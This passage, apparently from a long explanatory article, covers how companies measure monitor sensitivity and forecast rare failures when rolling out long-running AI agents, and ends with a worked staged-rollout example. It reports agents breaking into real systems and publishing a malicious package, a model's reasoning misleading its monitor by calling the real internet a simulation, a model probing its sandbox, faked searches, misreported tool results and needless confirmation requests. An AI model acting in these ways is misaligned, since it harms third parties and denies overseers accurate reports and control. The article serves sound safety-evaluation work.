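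Planted failures may be easier to find than real ones. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted. Anthropic later replayed three of its real incidents and found that auto mode would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 7% of the internal research model's. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 89%, since the incidents also contained actions that were not obviously dangerous. But Anthropic suggests that the 7% was so low because the internal research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary cybersecurity exercise, which auto mode was instructed to permit.

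Real failures often have a context that makes them look reasonable, which a planted command usually lacks. Planted cases also include only the failures that somebody at the company thought of. Copying real failures into long, otherwise ordinary transcripts would make a harder and more realistic test.

Replaying known incidents is one such test, but it rarely provides many cases. Anthropic's offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught two of the three incidents. If the three were a random sample of such failures, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's sensitivity would be 9% to 99%.

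### User reports and random audits

User reports offer another way to estimate s. If users report 20 failures and the monitoring had already flagged 15 of them, the estimate is 75%. This is correct only if the monitoring is equally likely to notice the failures that nobody reports. It probably isn't, because both users and monitoring are more likely to notice conspicuous failures.

Suppose a cohort has 100 failures. The agent produces obvious nonsense in 40 of them and quietly does the wrong thing in the other 60. The monitoring flags all 40 conspicuous failures and six of the quiet ones. Users report 20 of the conspicuous failures and none of the quiet ones. If user reports are used to check the monitoring, its sensitivity appears to be 100%, because it flagged every failure that users reported. Its actual sensitivity is 46% overall and 10% for quiet failures.

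OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents passed the same kind of test by flagging every interaction that employees had reported. This is good evidence that the monitor detects the problems employees notice. But failures can also go unreported, as they did in Anthropic's incidents. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had reported anything. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its malicious package, automatically removed the package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review.

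A random audit avoids this bias. The company picks runs at random, whether or not they caused an alert, and people read them in full. If the auditors find 12 failures and the monitoring had flagged 3 of them, s is about 25%.

When failures are rare, an audit must cover many runs to be likely to include one. If 1 run in 1,000 fails, an audit of 500 runs has only a 39% chance of including a failure. An audit of r runs that finds no failures is still useful because it puts an upper bound of about 3/r on the failure rate without any estimate of the monitoring's sensitivity, s. For 500 runs, the bound is 0.6%. Ten thousand monitored runs without an alert give a weaker bound if s is below 5%.

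Auditors miss failures too. If they notice a share h of the failures in the runs they read, the limit becomes 3/(h·r).

### Two-stage review

Reading every transcript carefully costs too much, so developers often use a cheap scan to choose which runs a slower reviewer will read. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, it first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. The scan selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed.

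Both stages have to work for a failure to count, so their sensitivities multiply:

s = s₁ × s₂

Here s₁ is the share of failures that the scan passes on, and s₂ is the share of those that the reviewer recognises. If s₁ is 80% and s₂ is 90%, the two steps together find 72% of failures. Even a better reviewer can't find a failure in a run that the scan has discarded. A scan for internet addresses could miss a break-in if the log left out the network traffic. It would also discard most failures that stay inside a company's own systems, such as a deleted backup, so Anthropic's search provides little evidence about those.

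The wide search found all four known incidents again. Four out of four puts the 95% lower limit on the search's sensitivity at only 47%. The test was also easy, since Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it started the search.

A company can estimate how many failures the scan misses by reading a random sample of the runs it did not flag. Suppose the scan flags 200 of 10,000 runs, and reviewers confirm eight failures among them. The company then reads 490 of the 9,800 unflagged runs and finds one more failure. Since the sample was a twentieth of the unflagged runs, the scan missed an estimated 20 failures. It therefore caught about 8 of 28, which puts s₁ at about 29%. But an estimate based on one failure is very uncertain. The scan could have missed anywhere from one to about 110 failures, so s₁ could be between 7% and 89%.

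Sampling is much less practical for very rare failures. If Anthropic's scan had discarded seven runs with break-ins, as many as the search found, reviewers would have had to read about 164 million of the 472 million discarded transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A company can reduce this number by sampling more heavily where a failure is most plausible, such as in cybersecurity runs, and then adjusting each result for the share of runs sampled.

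Some runs can also be missing from the set that is scanned. Anthropic had an AI agent carry out the July search so that it could disclose its incidents quickly, but the search missed the runs that the company found in August. Sampling the 141,006 runs in the July review could not have revealed the problem, because the missing runs were not among them. A company can look for such gaps by comparing the number of runs it reviewed with an independent count, such as one from its billing records.

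The July review found six of the seven runs with break-ins that the wider search found, or 86%. This is an upper limit on the review's sensitivity, since both searches may have missed the same runs.

### Failures discovered months later

Anthropic's earliest July disclosures concerned events in April, which had gone unnoticed for about three months because nobody had looked. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed for at least six months.

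Delays like these can make a short canary look clean. Suppose failures occur evenly over a canary that lasts W days, and the time until somebody notices each one follows an exponential distribution with a mean of d days. If the company makes its decision w days after the canary ends, the share of failures it knows about by then is:

s = 1 − (d/W) × (1 − e^(−W/d)) × e^(−w/d)

With a two-week canary and a mean delay of 90 days, the sensitivity s is 7.4% on the last day. If 1 run in 1,000 fails, a cohort of 10,000 runs should contain about ten failures, but there is a 48% chance that nobody has noticed any of them when the canary ends. The sensitivity rises to 66% if the company waits another 90 days, and to 87% if it waits 180. Unlike censored runs, runs with unnoticed failures have finished, but their failures are missing from the count.

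The company can correct the record later, but not in time to inform release decisions it has already made. It can assign each failure to the date it happened and recalculate the failure rate for that cohort, and it can run each new monitor on old transcripts.

More frequent checks shorten the delay before a failure is noticed, but *Toward Continuous Assurance* points out that they also increase cost and operational noise. The paper warns that some failures may be noticed only when it is too late to recover from them. If the mean delay is 90 days, a system that keeps deleted files for 30 days would save only 28% of the files that an agent deletes by mistake.

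### Why long runs are harder to judge

Reviewers can miss a failure even when they have the whole transcript. An agent may have permission to export customer records to a folder and to share that folder with a supplier. A reviewer who checks one action at a time would approve both actions, although together they leak the records.

In other cases, the failure begins with an early mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step, which nobody notices until the agent gets stuck in an endless loop. The paper notes that ordinary programs often stop with an error message where they fail, while an agent can fail silently and only later produce a wrong or unsafe result. The transcript of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), most of them irrelevant to any given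 failure.

Harm can also begin very late in a run. In one of the Opus 4.7 runs that ended in a break-in, the model took about 1,800 actions on its permitted target before it found the real company. A reviewer who read the first 87% of that transcript would have seen none of the attack.

### Hidden failures in 2,518 runs

Rahman and colleagues measured how often failures stay hidden in agents' runs on software repair, computer use and biological data analysis. Two people independently looked for the first wrong step in each run, judging each step by what the agent knew at that point, and a third person settled disagreements. The runs averaged about 31 steps and none had more than 200, so they were much shorter than the Anthropic runs with break-ins.

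After their first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake, and in only about one run in seven they noticed one without an error message. About 84% of failed software and computer-use runs ended with a step that looked correct by itself, so a monitor that read only the end of each run would miss most of these failures. In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, without a decisive mistake.

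Most of these failures were unsolved tasks, which a user may soon discover. The 65 unsafe actions in the study's safety audit are more relevant to a release decision, and they were even harder to detect. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of them, and the step-by-step labels marked 54% as correct. A simple scan for suspicious text patterns would have missed 77%. If a company used such a scan as its first stage of monitoring, 10,000 runs would provide no more evidence than 2,300 fully watched ones.

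Rahman and colleagues also tested six AI models as reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 92% of the flawed computer-use runs but only 32% of the flawed software runs, so a sensitivity measured on one type of task may be far too high for another. GPT-5.5 recognised 82% of the flawed software runs, but its results imply that it also flagged about 55% of the sound ones. At those rates, a reviewer checking 10,000 runs with ten failures would find about eight of the failures and raise about 5,500 false alarms. Newer models may do better, but any reviewer of rare failures must raise very few false alarms, or people will have to read most of the runs themselves.

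### When an agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

Many monitors are AI models that read an agent's written reasoning along with its actions. In Anthropic's replay, the offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and the monitor treated this as a reason to allow the activity. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

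Removing the reasoning can also make the monitor less effective. It caught the internal research model only because that model had identified the harm in its reasoning, and the harm was hard to recognise from the actions alone. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and review anything either version flags. In the replay, this would have caught all three incidents, though it would also produce more false alarms.

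A long run should give a monitor more chances to catch a failure. A monitor that flags 1% of harmful actions would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 if its judgements were independent. The chance is lower when the same misleading explanation recurs throughout the transcript, because the monitor is likely to make the same mistake each time.

In a replay of the three incidents, Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in all three. But Anthropic built them to detect this sort of failure, so the replay doesn't show how well they would detect an unfamiliar one. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A company that replaces the model in its agent therefore has to measure the sensitivity of its monitoring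 again.

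## Forecasting failures beyond the cohort

Even perfect monitoring shows only whether a run failed. Repeating the run can show how close it came to failing. Anthropic's reruns, for example, suggested that its internal research model had stopped its attack only by luck. Researchers use such reruns to forecast failures too rare to appear in a cohort. They can also replay old conversations with a new model before its release, which provides far more cases than a small cohort can.

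### Elicitation probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a model's response to it shows a particular behaviour. A developer can estimate this by sending the query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. Two queries may both get a harmless answer on the first try, even if one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion.

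For an agent, the equivalent of a query is a situation. If n situations with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ occur after release, and the agent runs once in each, then:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A few situations with high probabilities often account for most of this risk. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast Q(n), the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n. A company that tests 1,000 situations can estimate Q(100) fairly well and Q(1,000) roughly, but it has to extrapolate to get Q(100,000).

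### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

The extrapolation starts by converting each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that the highest values from many distributions behave like those of one standard curve, the Gumbel distribution. In a Gumbel tail, the share S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

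ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose the company tests 1,000 situations, and the fitted line puts Q(100) at 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and Q(1,000) at 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the line predicts that it will shrink by a quarter again at each step:

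| Number of situations | Elicitation probability that one of them should exceed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 (fitted) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (fitted) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 180 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 50 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 18 (forecast) |

A single run in each of the 1,000 situations would almost certainly have shown no failures, and the rule of three would have given the company only an upper bound on the failure rate.

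Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests, written by another model, for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that accurate. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside that range must often have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

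Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time. A log-normal fit, which uses all the scores instead of the ten highest, did so 72% of the time. The Gumbel method also did better in a test closer to agents' work, in which models with different system prompts answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. But a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it does when it has tools.

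### What repetition costs for long runs

For most of these results, Jones and colleagues used a shortcut, calculating the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. In a smaller test, they instead sampled 100 to 500 full responses to each query and searched them for a keyword. The method still worked fairly well, and when the highest elicitation probability passed 50% only among the later queries, it predicted this 75% of the time.

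The shortcut doesn't work for an agent whose failure depends on what its tools return. A single pass can't give the probability that a twenty-hour run will end with deleted backups, so the company has to repeat the run. Repeating 1,000 twenty-hour runs 100 times each would take two million run-hours. Even then, a situation with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 would have only a 9.5% chance of producing at least one failure in its 100 runs. In the example above, most of the ten highest estimates would be zero, so the company couldn't fit a line to them.

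Restarting a saved run shortly before a risky step costs much less than starting from the beginning. Anthropic examined its incidents this way. But this only measures the chance of failure from that point on, so the company still needs to know how often runs reach such a point.

### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Importance sampling reduces the number of repetitions by using a version of the model that fails more often. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create this unsafe version by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it writes. They then give each response a weight to correct for the change:

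estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ under the real model) / P(xᵢ under the unsafe version)

Here k is the number of responses, and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the real model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 responses and the unsafe version does so 20% of the time. Out of 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful, with an average weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is (100 × 1/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 responses from the real model, the chance of seeing even one harmful response is about 5%.

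In tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. Checking only one answer per query can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely response, but it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries. Slight rewordings also changed the results. For one request, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised another model's elicitation probability from about 1 in a million to 19%. An estimate for the exact words in a test may therefore be far from the risk when users phrase the same request differently.

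Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered version of the model to produce the rare event, while keeping it close enough to the original for the importance weights to stay stable. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. But the events were simple, such as the appearance of a particular word, and the outputs were at most 50 tokens long.

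Longer outputs are a problem because the weight multiplies one factor per token. Suppose the two versions' probabilities for each token differ by about 1%, randomly up or down. The weight typically drifts by about 7% after 50 tokens and by a factor of about 24 after 100,000, when a few enormous weights dominate the average. If the weights follow a log-normal distribution, about 22,000 weighted runs then give only as much information as one ordinary run. Angell and colleagues reduce the drift by letting the unsafe version write only the beginning of each response. A company could similarly alter its agent for a single step of a run, if it knew which step mattered.

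Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate how often a rare event occurs without altering the model. They start many responses at once and pause them at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely each seems to lead to the event. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations. Copies of a response split its weight equally, so five copies of a response with a weight of 1/100 have a weight of 1/500 each. The estimate is right on average however they form the groups, though poor groups make it less precise. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* restarted coding agents in a similar way, so the idea could suit long runs, but each copy of an agent would need its own copy of the files, servers and other systems the run had changed.

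Other methods also come from physics. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a splitting technique from particle simulation. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general framework that finds unusual outputs by repeatedly changing existing ones. When Yang and colleagues tried this framework on their own events, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, probably because small changes rarely lead from ordinary outputs to an isolated group of rare ones.

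Importance sampling is also dangerous to use on an agent with access to real backups, because it works by causing many failures. Those failures are acceptable when they are only text that nobody will act on.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's deployment simulation takes real conversations with an earlier model and replaces only the last response. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

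1. Choose conversations with the current model at random, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Measure how often each known kind occurs, using another model as a grader with fixed instructions.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

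The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, including disallowed sexual content and false claims about tool results. OpenAI registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective.

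Because the conversations are real, the model has few cues that it is being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from each group of conventional evaluations.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the existing test predicted 7. Three of the existing test's six misses were for extremism. Neither the old nor the new model had given any unsafe answers to those prompts, so the test predicted no change.

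A simpler forecast assumes that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so they can't use the simulation only where it works best.

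Four categories illustrate how mixed the results were. The rates are per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

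Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was that its rate would fall, but the rate tripled, leaving the forecast 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have given a forecast only about three times too low.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, so any gap had to come from the simulated environment. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software that served users, and has since corrected it.

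OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. This is accurate enough for many decisions about common failures. For a limit such as one destroyed backup in a million runs, the lowest failure rate the method can detect matters more than its median error.

### The detection floor

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It also says that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it would appear is 9.5%, the same as for the backup flaw in a cohort of 1,000 runs. Replaying conversations makes a larger sample possible, but that sample can still miss failures that are rare relative to its size.

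Finding an unknown kind of failure takes more cases than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they calculated that they could rule out, with 95% confidence, any that occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 responses. A kind at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average. The search found no new kinds, but the result depends on the assumption that it detects every kind with at least ten cases.

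There is little evidence for that assumption. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment that OpenAI knew of in these releases. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the search would have found it in a simulation of that model, but this was a retrospective test on one fairly common behaviour.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the company also tried its method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on the private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 64% of the time, somewhat better than chance.

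In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations for each model. A behaviour must occur about 3 times in 100,000 responses to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

Forecast errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to agents, such as misreporting tool results or claiming to have finished work, as in the other categories. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, so the sample includes little that resembles a long task. An outside evaluator could use WildChat to compare chatbots, but would learn little from it about a coding agent.

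### Simulating tools for an agent

The main forecasts also exclude most agent work. They cover only the next response in ChatGPT conversations and leave out conversations with attached files and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An agent's next response may involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

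Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools. They took about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, kept each one up to the last user message, and let GPT-5.5 continue from there. When GPT-5.5 called a tool, GPT-5.4 produced the result. It had access to:

- the original run, so that it could return the same result for the same call
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
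- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only connections to network services

To test how realistic the simulation was, Williams and colleagues showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 was also the agent, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted more misalignment in most categories, but Williams and colleagues don't compare these forecasts with later rates.

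The experiment shows that a simulation of agent work can look realistic and reproduce the known rates of an existing model. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, which may depend on details that a plausible simulation leaves out. Suppose an agent writes to the wrong record when two customers match the same search. A model imitating the search tool would probably return one customer, because most searches do. The simulated run would then look normal, and the failure would not occur.

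The original run also becomes less useful when the new model takes a different path. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, looked for a weakness in its sandbox where earlier models would have stopped. The old runs contain no tool results after that point, so the imitating model would have to invent them, including whether the sandbox had a weakness.

Replay saves time on long runs because a company can start the new agent at hour 19 of an old twenty-hour run and observe its late behaviour within an hour. But the old agent did the first 19 hours of work, so a failure that builds up from the new agent's own early mistakes would not appear. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That result may not apply to an agent that works for a day and keeps changing the files it depends on.

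### When the failure needs a new situation

Extrapolation assumes that the worst situations after release will be more extreme examples of those in the test. The backup flaw breaks this assumption. It appears only when a disk is full, and probably none of the 1,000 runs in the cohort includes a full disk. Repeating those runs doesn't fill the disk, so the estimated chance of deleting backups is almost zero in each of them. A line through the ten highest scores then predicts an almost zero chance after release, even if the agent deletes backups in 80% of the situations where the disk is full.

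Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse this problem. If a share ε of situations belongs to a rare, dangerous kind, the chance that it is missing from m test situations but appears among n later ones is:

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

If a kind of situation makes up 1 in 10,000 of all situations, the chance that it is absent from 1,000 test situations but appears among 200,000 later ones is about 90%. In a test on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, the Gumbel method's forecast was too low for all eleven models. The test measured risk as the chance that a response begins with an offensive word. Either a missing kind of prompt or a tail that rises faster than a straight line can cause such an error.

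Another curve might correct the second problem, but it would contain no information about the missing kind. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's scores on common and rare inputs are only weakly related, no method can predict its scores on rare inputs from common inputs alone. They propose training the model to strengthen this relationship. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. However, the training data included the rare kind of prompt, so the developer has to know about that kind already.

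Deployment simulation has the same weakness, because it can only replay situations that users of the old model have already encountered. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. If the company gives its agent access to payroll for the first time, the old conversations can't show what will happen.

A company can still forecast a failure whose trigger it knows by estimating separately how often the trigger occurs and how often it leads to failure. Suppose the old agent's logs contain 20 full disks in 200,000 runs. The company recreates a full disk in a sealed copy of its systems, and the new agent deletes the backups in 40 of 50 runs. The expected rate is 1/10,000 × 80%, or about 16 deletions in the next 200,000 runs. The company can make this forecast without any real deletions, but it would be wrong if the agent recognised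 the test and behaved differently. If nobody has thought of the trigger, the company can't estimate either number. At most, it can use the cohort to make a Good–Turing estimate of how often new kinds of failure will appear.

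## A staged rollout for a long-running agent, worked through

A company can use forecasts to work out where to look for trouble, but it still has to decide how many customers get an agent first, and for how long. In this invented example, a company has built an agent that maintains its customers' software. At full release the agent would work 200,000 run-hours a week, in runs that average two hours and last up to 20. The company will accept at most one serious failure, meaning harm that nobody can undo, per 100,000 run-hours. It plans to start with 1% of the work, or 2,000 run-hours a week.

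By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 run-hours without a serious failure, if runs are independent and somebody notices everything. Suppose the monitoring notices only 80% of serious failures (s = 0.8). Suppose also that each user starts about 41 runs with a correlation of 0.05, which gives a design effect D of 3. Then, roughly:

run-hours needed = 3 × D / (s × target rate) = 3 × 3 / (0.8 × 1/100,000) ≈ 1.1 million

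This takes about 560 weeks, or nearly 11 years, at 1% of the work, and less than six weeks at full release. Four weeks at 1% produce 8,000 run-hours, which count as about 2,100. Even if no serious failure occurs in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one per 700 run-hours, about 140 times the target.

To be likely to pass, the agent also has to be much better than the target. An agent that exactly met the target would get through 1.1 million run-hours without a noticed failure only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about 13 times lower than the target.

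### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Run-hours needed | Time at 1% of the work | Upper bound after four weeks, as a multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 million | 560 weeks | 140 |
| Monitoring notices every serious failure | 900,000 | 450 weeks | 110 |
| Monitoring notices 20% of them | 4.5 million | 2,250 weeks | 560 |
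| Design effect of 1 (independent runs) | 375,000 | 190 weeks | 47 |
| Design effect of 10 | 3.75 million | 1,900 weeks | 470 |
| 80% confidence instead of 95% | 600,000 | 300 weeks | 75 |
| One serious failure noticed | 1.8 million | 890 weeks | 220 |

Better monitoring would cut the time needed by at most a fifth, but if the monitoring turns out to detect only 20% of failures, the time quadruples. Lowering the design effect, which the company can partly control, can cut the time by up to two-thirds. If 400 users start ten runs each, instead of about 100 users starting 41 each, the design effect falls to 1.45 and the four-week bound falls to 68 times the target. But even with independent runs, perfect monitoring and only 80% confidence, the company would need 80 weeks at 1%.

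The most important assumption is that the cohort's tasks resemble later ones. It isn't in the table because no number of run-hours can make up for a mismatch. Suppose 5% of later run-hours go to database migrations, which nobody in the cohort attempts, and the agent causes a serious failure once per 1,000 run-hours of migration work. Migrations alone would bring the overall failure rate to five times the target, but none of these failures would appear in the cohort, however long it ran.

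### Stage sizes and hold times

The early stages can reveal an agent that badly misses its target before most customers have access to it, but they can't show that the agent meets the target. Suppose the company plans four stages of five weeks each. It bases each decision on evidence from the first four weeks and uses the fifth as a hold, when the cohort keeps working but doesn't grow or shrink. The hold leaves time for the last runs to finish, which can take up to 20 hours, for reviewers to read transcripts, and for customers to discover damaged files.

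The table shows the evidence at each decision, including work from earlier stages. The last two columns describe an agent that fails at ten times the target rate:

| Stage | Share of the work | Total run-hours | Upper bound if clean, as a multiple of the target | Chance that the company has noticed a serious failure | Serious failures so far if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 8,000 | 140 | 19% | 0.8 |
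| 2 | 5% | 50,000 | 23 | 74% | 5 |
| 3 | 20% | 220,000 | 5 | 99.7% | 22 |
| 4 | 50% | 660,000 | 1.7 | almost 100% | 66 |

Releasing this agent to every customer immediately would cause about 20 serious failures a week, compared with one every five weeks in stage 1. A more frequent failure, happening once per 1,000 run-hours, has an 88% chance of appearing in stage 1. If every stage is clean, the company reaches 1.1 million run-hours about 22 weeks after the start. By then, every customer has had the agent for almost two weeks.

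The company could also choose the size of each step with Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's method for deciding how fast a release may grow. If it is 92% sure beforehand that a certain fault is absent, and wants to be 95% sure that the fault will cause no failure in the next step, that step can be five times as large as all the failure-free work so far. Stage 1 ends with 10,000 run-hours, so the next step can be 50,000, which takes 25 weeks at 1%, five weeks at 5%, or less than two days at full release. The planned second stage uses exactly this allowance. As before, 92% is a plausible starting point only for a failure that some simple safeguard prevents.

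Each new stage should add new kinds of users and systems, not just more runs from the same ones. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini point out that a single test car cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive. Similarly, an agent that has worked for only one team has not encountered the full range of users and systems it would meet in a wider deployment.

A run should also stay on the version that started it. Google recommends this for jobs that pass through several workers, because a job that moves between the canary and the control mixes up their results. Any subagents the run starts should use the same version.

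### Testing the monitor and rehearsing the stop

In stage 1, the company can check its assumption that its monitoring catches 80% of failures. If the monitor finds 16 of 20 planted failures, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% lower confidence limit is 60%. Using the lower limit raises the required run-hours from 1.1 million to 1.5 million.

The company can also practise stopping the agent while little is at stake. In stage 1 about 12 agents are working at any moment, compared with about 1,200 at full release. A one-day delay in stopping them therefore adds about 290 run-hours in stage 1 and about 29,000 at full release. Stopping an agent can itself cause damage, for example if the agent is halfway through moving a customer's files.

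Lonkar recommends testing the rollback procedure in advance and naming who can order it. Restoring the old instructions may not be enough. If the new version has changed the agent's stored memory, engineers may also need a copy of the memory from before the release. If it has written to outside systems, they may need transactions that cancel the effects. Lonkar advises identifying irreversible actions before switching the agent on.

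### Budgets and stopping rules

The company sets separate limits for failures that engineers can reverse, such as a broken test environment, and for those they can't. It allows one reversible failure per 1,000 run-hours, or eight in the first four weeks and 200 a week at full release. It allows one irreversible failure per 100,000 run-hours, or 0.08 in the first four weeks and two a week at full release.

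A single irreversible failure in stage 1 should stop the rollout. If the agent just met the target, the company would have only about a 2% chance of noticing such a failure in that stage, so noticing one is strong evidence that the true rate is higher. At full release, an agent that just met the target would cause two of these failures a week, and withdrawing it each time would make it useless. The company could instead block the type of action involved until engineers find the cause.

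Some of these rules can run automatically. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, describe canary releases in which an agent is rolled back automatically after events such as a jump in rule violations, an alert about leaked data or abnormal tool calls. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that an agent gain autonomy on a particular skill only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, but lose it automatically when quality falls. This suits a company that would much rather wait an extra week than risk losing a database.

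Huo and colleagues recommend trying to rescue a failing run before rolling back, for instance by asking the agent to reflect on its error and try again. This may save the customer's work, but the company should still count the run as a failure if the agent would not have recovered by itself. Otherwise the agent's record improves because of the people watching it, who won't be there for most runs after release.

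### Checking the results every day

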